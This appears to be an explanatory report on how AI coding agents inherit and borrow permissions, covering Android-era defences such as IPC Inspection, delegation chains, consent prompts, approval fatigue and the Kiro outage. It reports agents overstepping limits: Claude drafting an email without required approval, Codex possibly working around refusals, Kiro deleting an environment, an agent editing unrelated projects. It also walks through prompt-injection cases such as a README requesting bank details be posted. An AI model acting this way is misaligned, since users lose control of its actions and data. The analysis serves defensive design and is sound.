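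*A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries* (Christan, 2026) ran 120 checks on Android 17 and confirmed 54 gaps on a phone. Christan chose places where gaps seemed likely, so the study gives no overall failure rate. But enforcement held in 8 of 29 tests of content providers and 4 of 14 tests of services, where Android offers ways to check each request. It held in none of the 11 tests of broadcast receivers, the type of component that the Settings attack used. This rough comparison suggests that protection is more reliable when the platform helps provide it.

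### IPC Inspection

Felt and colleagues also wanted the platform to provide the protection. They argued that the developer of a privileged application has little reason to prevent these attacks, because the harm falls on the user and the application keeps working. Their defense, *IPC Inspection*, is a change to the operating system. IPC stands for inter-process communication, the messages programs send each other.

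Call the program making a request R and the deputy that receives it D. The system then applies these rules:

1. Each program starts with the permissions the user gave it.
2. When R sends D a message, D keeps only the permissions that both hold. In symbols, Pₜ(D) = Pₜ₋₁(D) ∩ Pₜ₋₁(R), where Pₜ(D) is the set of D's permissions after step t and ∩ means the overlap between two sets.
3. R's permissions do not change.
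4. D can refuse messages from programs it does not want to serve.

Starting a program counts as sending it a message. Restrictions also accumulate along a chain of messages. If R messages a second program, which then messages D, D keeps only the permissions that all three hold. No message can give a program more permissions than it began with.

Rule 4 prevents an obvious form of sabotage. Suppose a photo-sharing website has permission to use the camera and displays advertisements that have no permissions. Accepting a message from an advertisement would remove the site's camera permission, so the site should refuse such messages.

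When the system removes a permission, it records in a *blame map* which requester caused the loss. If D later needs that permission, the system can use the map to name both programs in a prompt, such as "Allow R and D to send text messages?" The user would learn much more from this joint prompt than from a Mac dialog that names only the responsible process. The researchers included the blame map but not the prompt in their Android prototype, and they noted that someone would have to test whether users understood such temporary permissions.

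The blame map is less useful for investigating who acted in an incident. It shows why a program lost a permission, but it has no entry for an action that went ahead because every program in the chain was allowed to take it.

The prototype stopped all the attacks the team had built, including the one on Settings.

### A terminal, an agent and a helper

Suppose a computer applied these rules to an agent that runs in a terminal and sometimes asks a helper application for information. The user has given each of them different permissions.

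| Program | Granted by the user | Usable with plain inheritance | Usable with IPC Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | documents, contacts, network | documents, contacts, network | documents, contacts, network |
| Agent | documents, network | documents, contacts, network | documents, network |
| Helper | documents, contacts, screen recording | documents, contacts, screen recording | documents |

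Starting the agent counts as a message from the terminal. The agent keeps only the permissions that it and the terminal both have, which are documents and network. The agent then asks the helper for a colleague's phone number. The helper has permission for documents, contacts and screen recording, but the agent has only the first of these, so the helper loses the other two. The blame map lists the agent as the cause of both losses. When the helper tries to read the contacts, the system refuses or asks whether the agent and the helper may read them together. The terminal's permission for contacts makes no difference, because the agent lacks that permission.

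With plain inheritance, the agent would have used the terminal's access to contacts without asking anyone. It could also have had the helper record the screen. In total, it could have used all four permissions, compared with two under IPC Inspection.

This result depends on the agent having its own permission list, and an agent in Terminal on a Mac usually has none. If the system treated the agent as part of Terminal, it would detect no message between applications and would remove no permissions. If it treated the agent as a separate program with an empty list, neither the agent nor any helper it contacted could do anything that needed a permission.

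Felt and colleagues treat a continuous two-way stream between programs as messages in both directions, and they reduce the permissions of both programs. A terminal passes typed text to the agent and displays whatever the agent prints, so applying this rule strictly would remove the terminal's access to contacts too. The user's own commands that need contacts would then fail, even if they had nothing to do with the agent.

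### What the rule costs and what it misses

A program may receive a request while its user is using it for something else, and removing its permissions then would interrupt the user. The Android prototype therefore starts a second copy of the program, with reduced permissions, to handle the request. Extra copies use memory and battery. Felt and colleagues expected few copies to be open at once, because a person usually finishes one action and returns to the original application. An agent that makes many requests at the same time would not follow that pattern.

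Some programs can run only one copy at a time. Android's music player was one of these because it had to keep track of what was playing, and its single copy would lose more permissions with each message it received. To prevent this, its developer would have to accept requests only from applications that held all the player's permissions. ScrobbleDroid, which published lists of the songs a user had played, would have needed four more permissions to keep using the player.

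More awkwardly, IPC Inspection can make an application request a permission it wouldn't otherwise need. Beer Cloud, which found nearby bars that served a particular beer, identified the beer by asking a separate barcode scanner to read the label. The scanner had permission to use the camera and asked the user before acting. Beer Cloud itself had no camera permission. Under IPC Inspection, it would have to request one just to use the scanner, and could then use the camera by itself at any time. To avoid this, Felt and colleagues suggested a temporary permission, requested when needed.

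In *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android*, Bugiel, Davi and colleagues criticize existing defenses for giving some applications more privileges than they need. This matters for agents because a narrow helper can be a good safety measure. For example, a calendar helper could tell an agent which hours are free without revealing the appointments. IPC Inspection would prevent this unless the agent also had permission to read the calendar, which the helper was meant to avoid. Gorski found a few legitimate services of this type, which made fewer checks than the functions they called but returned only part of the data.

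Bugiel and colleagues also object that IPC Inspection does not deal with applications that cooperate on purpose. In the Soundcomber attack, one application that could record audio and another that could use the internet worked together to steal a credit card number the user spoke during a call. They could exchange the data through Android's own system components instead of sending each other messages. Bugiel and colleagues therefore monitored files and network connections as well as messages. Two agents working in the same project folder have a similar channel, since one can leave a note for the other in a file.

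### The remedies Felt and colleagues rejected

The team considered several older techniques before designing IPC Inspection. Their objections to these techniques concerned phones and browsers in 2011, and not all of them apply equally well to agents.

**Capabilities.** Hardy's remedy for the Tymshare compiler was to make the requester supply a capability, a token that permits the action it wanted. Felt and colleagues rejected this because a badly written deputy could still use its own token instead of the requester's. In an agent, the model might choose which token to use, and prompt injection can influence that choice. Capabilities are more promising if the agent's software keeps the tokens away from the model and supplies only those the task needs. An agent with no token for the public bug tracker could not post bank details there, even if a README contained instructions to do so.

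**Taint tracking** marks data from the requester and follows the mark through the deputy, so the system can recognize a protected call that the data influenced. Felt and colleagues cited a slowdown of more than tenfold for tracking every kind of influence, and expected the marks to spread until they restricted far too much. With a language model, the marks would spread at once, because any call the agent makes after reading a README could depend on it. The agent's software could instead mark the entire session as affected, which would add little overhead but be imprecise.

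**Stack inspection.** A running program keeps a list, called the stack, of the function calls still in progress. Stack inspection refuses a protected call if an unprivileged program appears in that list. It fails when the deputy does the work later, because the requester is no longer on the stack. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of the stack is the chain of parent processes from `cat` back to Terminal. The author of a README that the agent read is not in that chain, because none of the author's programs called anything.

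**History-based access control.** Trusted code loses permissions after any contact with untrusted code, including when it receives a returned value. The developer can restore the permissions after checking the value. Felt and colleagues objected that this approach depends on the software that executes each programming language, and that developers might restore permissions automatically whenever something failed. It is probably the best fit of the four for agents, because it takes account of what a program has received. But the second objection still applies, because an approval prompt can restore an agent's permissions and users might approve every prompt.

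### Intersecting permissions along a chain of agents

The intersection rule is easiest to extend to agents that pass work to each other. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains injected text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. Under the intersection rule, the first agent would still have passed on the request, but the payment would have failed because the finance agent would have kept only the permissions it shared with a read-only agent.

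*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to tools, so an agent at the end of a chain can use only the tools that every agent in the chain may use. If any agent in the chain needs a person's approval for an action, the whole chain needs it, so no agent can avoid the requirement by delegating.

Taking the lower of two limits, as Felt and colleagues proposed, isn't enough to control spending, because an agent with $5 left could start three sub-agents with $5 each. Tripathi and colleagues make the agent divide its remaining budget among its sub-agents. In their evaluation, their system intervened in 94.8% of policy violations and completed 86.9% of tasks.

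The difficult part is making every tool respect the reduced permissions. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) intersects permissions along the chain and stops the task if none remain. But each tool has to apply the permissions it receives with the request instead of those attached to its own credential. This brings back the reliance on individual developers that Felt and colleagues wanted to avoid. Besanson evaluated the system on a simulated purchasing task, which cannot show how real tools would behave.

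*AGENTCAP* (2026) puts the restrictions into the credential. An agent that delegates work signs a new token, which can narrow the permissions in its own token but not widen them. Before accepting the new token, a verifier checks every signature and restriction from the last agent back to the original grant, and whether any token in that chain has been revoked. It never reuses an earlier result. This helps with a problem described in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, where agents keep working with withdrawn permissions because the system checked them only at the start of a long task.

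Even a correctly enforced intersection of two agents' permissions may be too broad. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that an agent pass on only the permissions a sub-task needs, which may be far fewer than the two agents share. The difference is large for coding agents. If both agents may use the shell tool, the intersection includes it, and a shell can reach almost everything in the user's account. The system therefore needs to check the arguments of each call, such as the file name, as well as the tool's name. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks, none of which checked arguments by default.

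The same survey reports better results for SEAgent, introduced in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026). SEAgent enforces a fixed policy on how information moves between agents and tools, and it blocked attacks, including those in which one agent misused another's privileges. Felt and colleagues had rejected such policies for Android because two applications often each held a permission the other lacked, so a strict policy would have stopped one from receiving the other's replies.

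Adding the user's permissions to the intersection also keeps users from exploiting an agent's greater access, which is a common problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) counts a command as a confused deputy attack only if the user giving it lacks access that the agent has. In its example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries. The request would fail if the agent could use only the permissions it shared with that employee.

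The README attack from the first section does not meet this definition. The developer and the agent are both allowed to read the bank file, so the intersection of their permissions still includes it. The only person without permission is the README's author, who is not in the chain.

### When the reply carries the instruction

IPC Inspection does not reduce a program's permissions when the program receives a reply to its own request. Felt and colleagues knew that a malicious reply could make a privileged program do something harmful, but they thought this was uncommon and did not want to break ordinary applications. Beer Cloud is one application that would have broken. After receiving the scanner's result, it sent the name of the beer and the user's location to its server. The scanner had no location permission, so if replies had reduced permissions, Beer Cloud would have lost its location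 permission when it received the result. Security researchers call this the *self-revocation problem*.

Replies are much more dangerous for an agent, because they can carry prompt injection. Dropping the exception so that replies reduce permissions too would produce poor results.

Suppose the agent with documents and network permissions asks a web-reading tool for a page, and the tool has only network permission. After the tool replies, the agent also has only network permission, so it can no longer save its summary in Documents. But it can still send out anything already in its context window, including bank details it read earlier. Felt and colleagues did not set out to prevent such leaks, because their system controlled access to data, not what a program did with data it had already obtained.

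If the agent runs `cat` to read the README, `cat` runs with the agent's permissions. Its reply therefore doesn't reduce those permissions, even though a stranger wrote the text.

A program's permissions are evidently a poor guide to how much to trust the text it delivers. The system could instead treat the README as a message from its author, who has no permissions on this computer. The agent would then lose all its permissions when it read the README, which would be safe but would leave it unable to do much work on the project.

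Newer designs fall between these extremes. *APPA* (2026) attaches a label to the agent's work, and each tool result that the agent's software admits can lower that label. Each tool has its own conditions for use, such as a minimum level of trust or a limit on who may receive the data. After reading a stranger's web page, an agent might therefore still be allowed to save a file but not send an email.

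Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tested a related approach that checks each request against what has already happened in the session. The tests inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results do not depend on whether a model would have followed the attacker's instructions. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for prompt injection, the approach reduced the rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero. It also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in another test set, InjecAgent.

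Under these checks, the share of useful work the agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. This reduction matters, but it is far less limiting than losing every permission after reading an untrusted file. However, the attacks came from existing test sets, and someone who knew the rules might find a harmful call that they allow.

Saved information presents a similar problem. A deputy under IPC Inspection could store a request and later carry it out with the deputy's full permissions. Felt and colleagues expected well-meaning applications to do this rarely, but agents often keep notes and memories for later sessions. An instruction from a README could enter those notes and later influence an agent with more permissions. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives each memory the lowest authority of anything that went into it, and only the owner can raise that authority.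 Under ClawMMU, restoring a saved copy of the agent does not restore authority that the owner has revoked.

Permission rules alone cannot prevent every leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026) shows that narrowing permissions at each delegation can keep data from reaching destinations the agent may not use. But it also proves that a monitor that ignores both the content and the amount of what the agent sends cannot prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. For example, if the developer has asked the agent to file reports on a public bug tracker, the agent needs permission to post there, and only a check on the text of each report could keep the bank details out.

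## Asking the user to consent to the agent

Someone has to decide which permissions an agent has before any rule can limit them. A developer who starts an agent in Terminal has usually decided only what Terminal may do, perhaps years ago. It is debatable whether that decision counts as consent to the agent. The obvious remedy is to ask the user again, but experiments with permission prompts suggest that many people approve them without much thought.

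### Whether permission for Terminal covers the agent

One argument is that launching the agent already counts as consent. The developer typed the agent's name, knew it would run commands, and had given Terminal Full Disk Access so that tools, including agents, would work there. macOS already works on a similar principle when a user picks a file in an Open dialog. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* examines whether a button click or page change on a phone can likewise count as evidence that the user authorized access to something sensitive. Another argument against asking again is that people who face too many requests in harmless situations may start approving all of them, as Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) warn in *Android Permissions Remystified*.

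The argument against treating this permission as consent to the agent is that the developer gave it earlier and for another purpose. When the developer added Terminal to the list, the permission was for commands like `ls`, which do much the same thing every time and which the developer chose one by one, but an agent chooses its own commands. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that consent at installation assumes people know in advance what a program will need, whereas an agent's needs often emerge as it works. The problem is worse when the permission predates the agent altogether.

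The argument that unpredictability cancels consent is too broad, because it would also apply to the installation scripts and build tools that Terminal has always run. These contain other people's code, and few developers could say what all of it does.

The comparison with the Open dialog has a different weakness, which is that a user who starts an agent chooses only a task, not the specific file they would pick in the dialog. Starting the agent is therefore good evidence of consent to read the project notes the developer asked about, but poor evidence of consent to read the bank file beside them.

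Survey answers support this distinction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 61.7% of respondents would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, but 98.1% were more willing to grant a permission if it was read-only. Running `cat` on a bank file is read-only, but it also accesses sensitive data. Software that sorts requests by type of action, as Claude Code does with its list of read-only commands, would allow it, while most of these respondents would apparently refuse. The survey measured stated preferences, though, and some respondents may have given their terminals Full Disk Access.

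Anthropic has met a related problem with the classifier model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what the user had authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated an earlier or vaguer approval as covering the action. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history. If approval from earlier in the same session doesn't cover such an action, a setting from two years ago is even less likely to cover it.

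Whether a permission amounts to consent also depends on why the user granted it. A developer who gave Terminal Full Disk Access because an agent had failed to read the Documents folder has come close to consenting to that agent reading it, but one who did so for a backup script, before installing any agent, has not consented to an agent reading anything. macOS allows the agent the same access in both cases.

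### Four times to ask

A system can ask for consent when the user installs a program, when the program first needs something, before each action, or once for a whole task.

| When the system asks | What the user sees | What the system stores | How the user withdraws consent | Whether it reaches subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | A list of permissions, before there is any task | Permission for the whole application | Removes the application or disconnects the account | Yes, as part of the application |
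| At first use | A dialog with an application's name and a type of data | A lasting answer for that application | Changes it in system settings, if the program appears there | Yes, if the system traces them to the same application |
| Per action | A command, file name or tool call | Nothing, or a rule if the user chooses "don't ask again" | Deletes the rule, though finished actions stand | Stored rules usually do |
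| Per task | A plan, or a folder and a set of tools | Permission for the session | Ends the session, unless the saved session keeps the permission | Yes, unless the software narrows what it passes on |

Android originally asked users to approve an application's permissions when they installed it. Egelman (2012) cites a laboratory experiment in which only 17% of participants looked at the permissions while installing an application, and 42% did not know permissions existed. An agent's list of permissions would also have to be very broad, because nobody knows at installation what the user will ask it to do. Wu and colleagues think consent at installation could still suit connecting an agent to an online account.

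Android later moved to asking at first use and keeping the answer indefinitely. macOS consent prompts work in roughly the same way. The user has some context because the prompt appears while something is happening. But the answer still applies after that context has changed, and on a Mac it usually applies to the host application. Wu and colleagues add that an agent may need many pieces of data for one request, so a dialog for each would interrupt the user constantly.

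Coding agents mostly ask per action, at least in their manual modes. This gives the user the most specific information and the most prompts.

Consent per task is less common, but there is some evidence that people take it more seriously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval and only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in terms the user can judge. But users also reject plans because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure attention to security. An approved plan also limits the agent only if software turns it into rules about files, tools and network addresses.

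Having users write those rules may not help much. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on automated review by a model, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. The participants who wrote them had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make the decisions during the work, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

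Subagents complicate all four arrangements. Anthropic explains that inside a subagent, the parent agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so anything the parent requests looks as if the user had authorized it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the parent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. It checks the subagent's actions again before the results go back. The first check can stop the work, but the second only adds a warning. People can't easily do this checking themselves. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed said it was impossible to perceive what subagents were doing or which instructions they were using.

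### How people answer the prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, half of them working in Sweden, and then surveyed a broader group of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

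A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true figure is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked similar. Another said that with a three-hour deadline they would read nothing, test the result afterwards and ship it.

These findings are based on people's own accounts of their behavior. The participants volunteered, many through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented. The survey offered fixed answers drawn from the interviews. Its percentages may not apply to developers in general.

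Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post on auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands that deserve approval. Testing whether users notice dangerous commands requires showing them one.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

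The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but some of the difference could come from who reached 50 prompts, since people who approve everything quickly get there sooner.

This result calls for caution because the testers had no files of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the figures while arguing for auto mode as the default. But even if developers caught dangerous commands three times as often on their own machines, they would still miss most of them. Older evidence is consistent with this result. In *How to Ask for Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which 95% of participants consented to fake versions of the Windows dialog that asks for administrator approval.

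Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm, the sample contained only flagged sessions, and people who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

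Many users no longer see the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can start any other program. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, but they apply again when the user switches back. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

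### What an approval proves

An investigator may find a record that the user approved the command that caused the damage. If people approve 97% of requests and miss most of the dangerous ones, that record is weak evidence that the user read the request or understood the command.

Even a user who reads the prompt carefully may not have enough information to judge the action. A prompt to run `python build.py` doesn't show what the script does, and the agent may have edited it a minute earlier. Salerno and colleagues also interviewed a practitioner who approved an action expecting one thing, but the agent did another.

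In some cases no one approved the agent's action. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude chatbot with a tool set to "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser console showed the request with `approvalRequired: false`. Claude wrote that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. Someone who later looked only at the setting would have assumed that the user had approved the draft.

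Users may also be wrong about which program they are dealing with. Thompson, Johnson and colleagues (2013) studied this on Android phones in *When it's better to ask forgiveness than get permission*. They designed displays showing which application was responsible for an action, then simulated misbehaving applications in a laboratory and tested whether people could identify the responsible one. Among participants who noticed the misbehavior, the new displays worked significantly better than Android's existing ones. This is encouraging for showing the responsible program after the fact, but each action in the study came from a single application. If an agent running inside Terminal accessed a file, a user could correctly trace the access to Terminal and still not realize that the agent was responsible.

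More recent evidence suggests that attribution remains difficult even without agents. Harbach and Johnson (2026) asked 4,400 people in one study and 3,057 in another which parts of the screen come from the browser or the operating system. On mobile devices, Chrome users identified the source correctly in only 53% of cases. It is probably even harder to recognize an agent behind a consent dialog that names only Terminal.

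Approvals would be better evidence if the record included the exact text shown, how long it was displayed, how many prompts came before it and whether the user ever refused one. A refusal or correction shows that the user was paying some attention, while an approval given after two seconds, following 60 others, shows almost no attention.

### Learning what the user would allow

If people tire of prompts, software could learn their preferences and answer for them. Wu and colleagues tested this with 205 people in the United States, later excluding two for invalid responses. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with tools for booking travel, banking, shopping and similar tasks. They could allow or refuse each request, either just that time or always. In five of the questions, the assistant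 requested some data that the task didn't need, and every question warned that this might happen.

All but 3% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. They shared it about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they had correctly identified it as unnecessary. They were more protective of obviously sensitive items, and withheld their Social Security number in 46.3% of cases where the task required it.

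The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Using only its highest-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but covered only about a quarter of the requests.

The 85.1% looks less impressive given that participants had allowed sharing in 5,244 of those 7,563 decisions. An assistant that always allowed sharing would have been right 69% of the time. The model did worse than that (66.9%) for people whose earlier decisions it didn't have. It also wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, which is more worrying for private data than wrongly refusing a request.

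More fundamentally, the model predicts what people choose, which may not be what they want. Almost all participants shared data they didn't need to share, so a model that predicted their choices perfectly would overshare too. Salerno and colleagues warn against inferring preferences from approvals in coding agents, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that learned from Claude Code's 97% approval rate would mostly learn to approve.

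The study used imagined requests for personal data, and the researchers decided which data each tool needed. It didn't test commands that change or delete things. People's decisions differed most for items like account credentials and passport documents, and hardly at all for music history. This suggests that software could safely guess people's decisions about data like music history and interrupt them only to ask about items like credentials and passports.

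### Refusing and withdrawing

Users also need a way to change their minds about permissions. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems between April and June 2026, and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight of the proposals came from peer-reviewed publications, 12 from preprints and one from an open-source project. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. Two other systems changed their rules automatically after the user allowed or denied something, and the user couldn't undo the change.

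The commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was an exception. Once it had permission to read or delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke that permission inside the application. New sessions started without it, but reopening an old session from the history restored it. The user had to rely on the operating system's settings or uninstall the application. These tests predate Anthropic's changes to its permission modes in August and October, and companies revise such products often, so anyone relying on the result should repeat the test. It takes a few minutes to grant access to a test folder, try to revoke it, then reopen the old session and ask for a file.

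OpenAI's ChatGPT also had different consent requirements in different modes. In its ordinary chat mode, it required approval for every action covered by a permission setting. Agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings, and ChatGPT opened Gmail there without the approval it needed elsewhere.

Refusing a request is also difficult because agents look for other ways to finish a task. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals. If a user refuses access to a passwords file, the agent can respect that by finding a way to work without the file, but not by getting the same passwords from somewhere else. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users separate options for refusing one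 action and ruling out a whole approach.

When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user. The instruction works only if the model follows it, but the caps on blocks limit how long the agent can keep trying.

### A request that names the agent

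Suppose the developer from the earlier example wants a summary of the notes for a project called Aurora, kept in a subfolder of Documents. A better consent request might look like this:

> **Claude Code, running in Terminal, wants to read files in Documents/Aurora.**
>
> Purpose: summarize the project notes, as you asked at 10:42.
>
> Duration: until the summary is finished, or 30 minutes at most.
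>
> Subagents may read the same folder. Anthropic's servers will process the text.
>
> Allow · Choose another folder · Refuse this request · Refuse, and don't look for another way to get these files

The consent prompt names both the agent and its host application, like the joint prompt that Felt and colleagues suggested for Android. It also gives the developer the details needed to judge the request. Current systems can enforce some of this.

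| Part of the request | What can enforce it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Host: Terminal | macOS applies Terminal's privacy settings | Little, though the user should check which process is responsible |
| Agent: Claude Code | macOS, if the agent is responsible for itself | In an ordinary Terminal session, macOS applies Terminal's settings to the agent |
| Resource: read files in Aurora | A sandbox can restrict shell commands to the folder | Consent to Documents covers the whole folder |
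| Purpose: summarize the notes | A classifier can compare actions with the user's request | No fixed rule can recognize every action that serves the purpose |
| Duration: 30 minutes | The agent's software can end the session | macOS keeps its answer indefinitely, and the model may already have the text |
| Subagents: same folder only | A sandbox around the whole agent | Subagents may inherit everything their parent can use |

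The purpose is the hardest part to enforce. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, and it had permission for every edit. Limiting its access to a narrower folder would have prevented this without any need to interpret the user's purpose.

For the notes, the developer can get fairly close to this request today by copying Aurora into a separate folder outside Documents, removing anything sensitive, and running the whole agent in a sandbox that can reach only that folder and Anthropic's servers. Deleting the copy afterwards ends the agent's access to the files. The connection to Anthropic has to stay open because the model runs on its servers, so Anthropic receives whatever the agent reads. Only one of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed considered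 users who want to keep data from the agent's provider. A user who objects to sharing data with the provider needs a model that runs on their own machine.

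## Giving the agent its own account

Even after a user is asked to consent to an agent using one folder, the agent can still use everything else the user's account can access. A more thorough remedy is to run the agent under its own account, with separate permissions and a separate name in the logs. Microsoft has been adding such accounts to Windows since October 2025. They remove much of the access an agent would otherwise inherit from its user. But someone still has to keep the new account's permissions narrow, and a log entry with the agent's name doesn't show which person gave it the task.

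### What an agent can borrow

A coding agent can read every file in its user's home directory and call any internal service that the user's session can reach, as dipjyoti (2026) points out in *Containing AI Agents at the OS Level*. macOS protects a few folders from the agent, but the agent can still use the user's access to much more than files.

| What the agent can borrow | How the agent gets it | A check to run first |
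|---|---|---|
| Files | Its processes run under the user's account | `ls -la ~/.ssh ~/.aws ~/.config` |
| Environment variables | A child process normally receives a copy of its parent's variables | `awk 'BEGIN { for (k in ENVIRON) print k }'` |
| Saved tokens and keys | Command-line tools keep them in files or a keychain and often use them without asking | `gh auth status` for GitHub, `ssh-add -l` for login keys |
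| Cloud roles | Cloud tools use a saved sign-in or a role attached to the machine | `aws sts get-caller-identity` for Amazon's cloud |
| Logged-in browser sessions | The agent controls the browser or copies its cookies | List the sites signed in under the browser profile the agent will use |

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to pass access tokens. The command in the table prints only the names, so no secrets appear on the screen. It's best to run these checks in the same terminal or editor that will start the agent, because another window may have different variables. Users should type the commands themselves, since an agent would send the output to the model's provider.

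An agent can use a token without seeing it. If the agent runs `git push`, Git may fetch the developer's saved token from the keychain and send it to the server without the token reaching the model. A filter that hides secrets from the model therefore doesn't stop the agent from acting as the developer.

A cloud role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. The `aws` command shows which role the terminal is using but not what that role allows, so the user also has to read the role's policies.

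### Local tool servers

Many agents also use tool servers, programs that offer extra tools such as database queries or browser control. Most follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When a tool server runs on the user's own machine, the agent's software usually starts it as a child process, so it also runs under the user's account. Even a server that only looks up the weather can then read the same files as the agent, and it may receive the same environment variables and any token in its configuration.

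Restricting a tool server doesn't restrict what the agent can do outside it. Suppose the developer gives a database tool server a read-only password but keeps the full-access password in a settings file. The agent can't change the database through the server, but it can read the file from its shell and use that password to connect directly.

The reverse problem occurs when a sandbox covers the agent's shell commands but not its tool servers. GitHub Copilot's sandbox worked this way in its 2026 preview, with separate controls for tool servers. An agent that can't open a file in its shell might use a server to open it, which is permission re-delegation again. Anyone checking an agent should list its tool servers and find out which account each one uses, which tokens it receives and whether the sandbox covers it.

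### The Cost Explorer outage

An outage at Amazon involved borrowed permissions of this kind. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was responsible, but Amazon said the cause was the access controls for an engineer's role.

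The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a February 2026 newspaper report in which four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had allowed Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers also didn't need the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

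Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls," and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption had not affected computing, storage, databases or AI services, and that no customers had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

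The two sides also disagree about a second outage, which employees said involved another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this event had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false." A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon, correcting the location without denying that the event occurred.

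For the Cost Explorer outage, the four questions from the first section help separate the real disagreement from the rest.

| Question | Employees, in the Financial Times | Amazon | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose permission did the action use? | The operator's | The engineer's role, which was too broad | No |
| Which program made the call? | Kiro | AI tools "were involved" | Not directly |
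| Did a person or the model choose the action? | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | "Not an AI autonomy issue" | Probably |
| Whose words prompted it? | Engineers allowed Kiro to make changes | No account of the request | Amazon doesn't answer |

The closest thing to a contradiction is over who chose the deletion. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default, but doesn't say whether it asked that day or whether the engineer agreed. If the engineer approved the deletion, both the engineer and the model took part in the choice, but the model may have chosen alone if the engineer had turned approvals off. Kiro's session log would probably show what happened, but Amazon's public statements don't include it.

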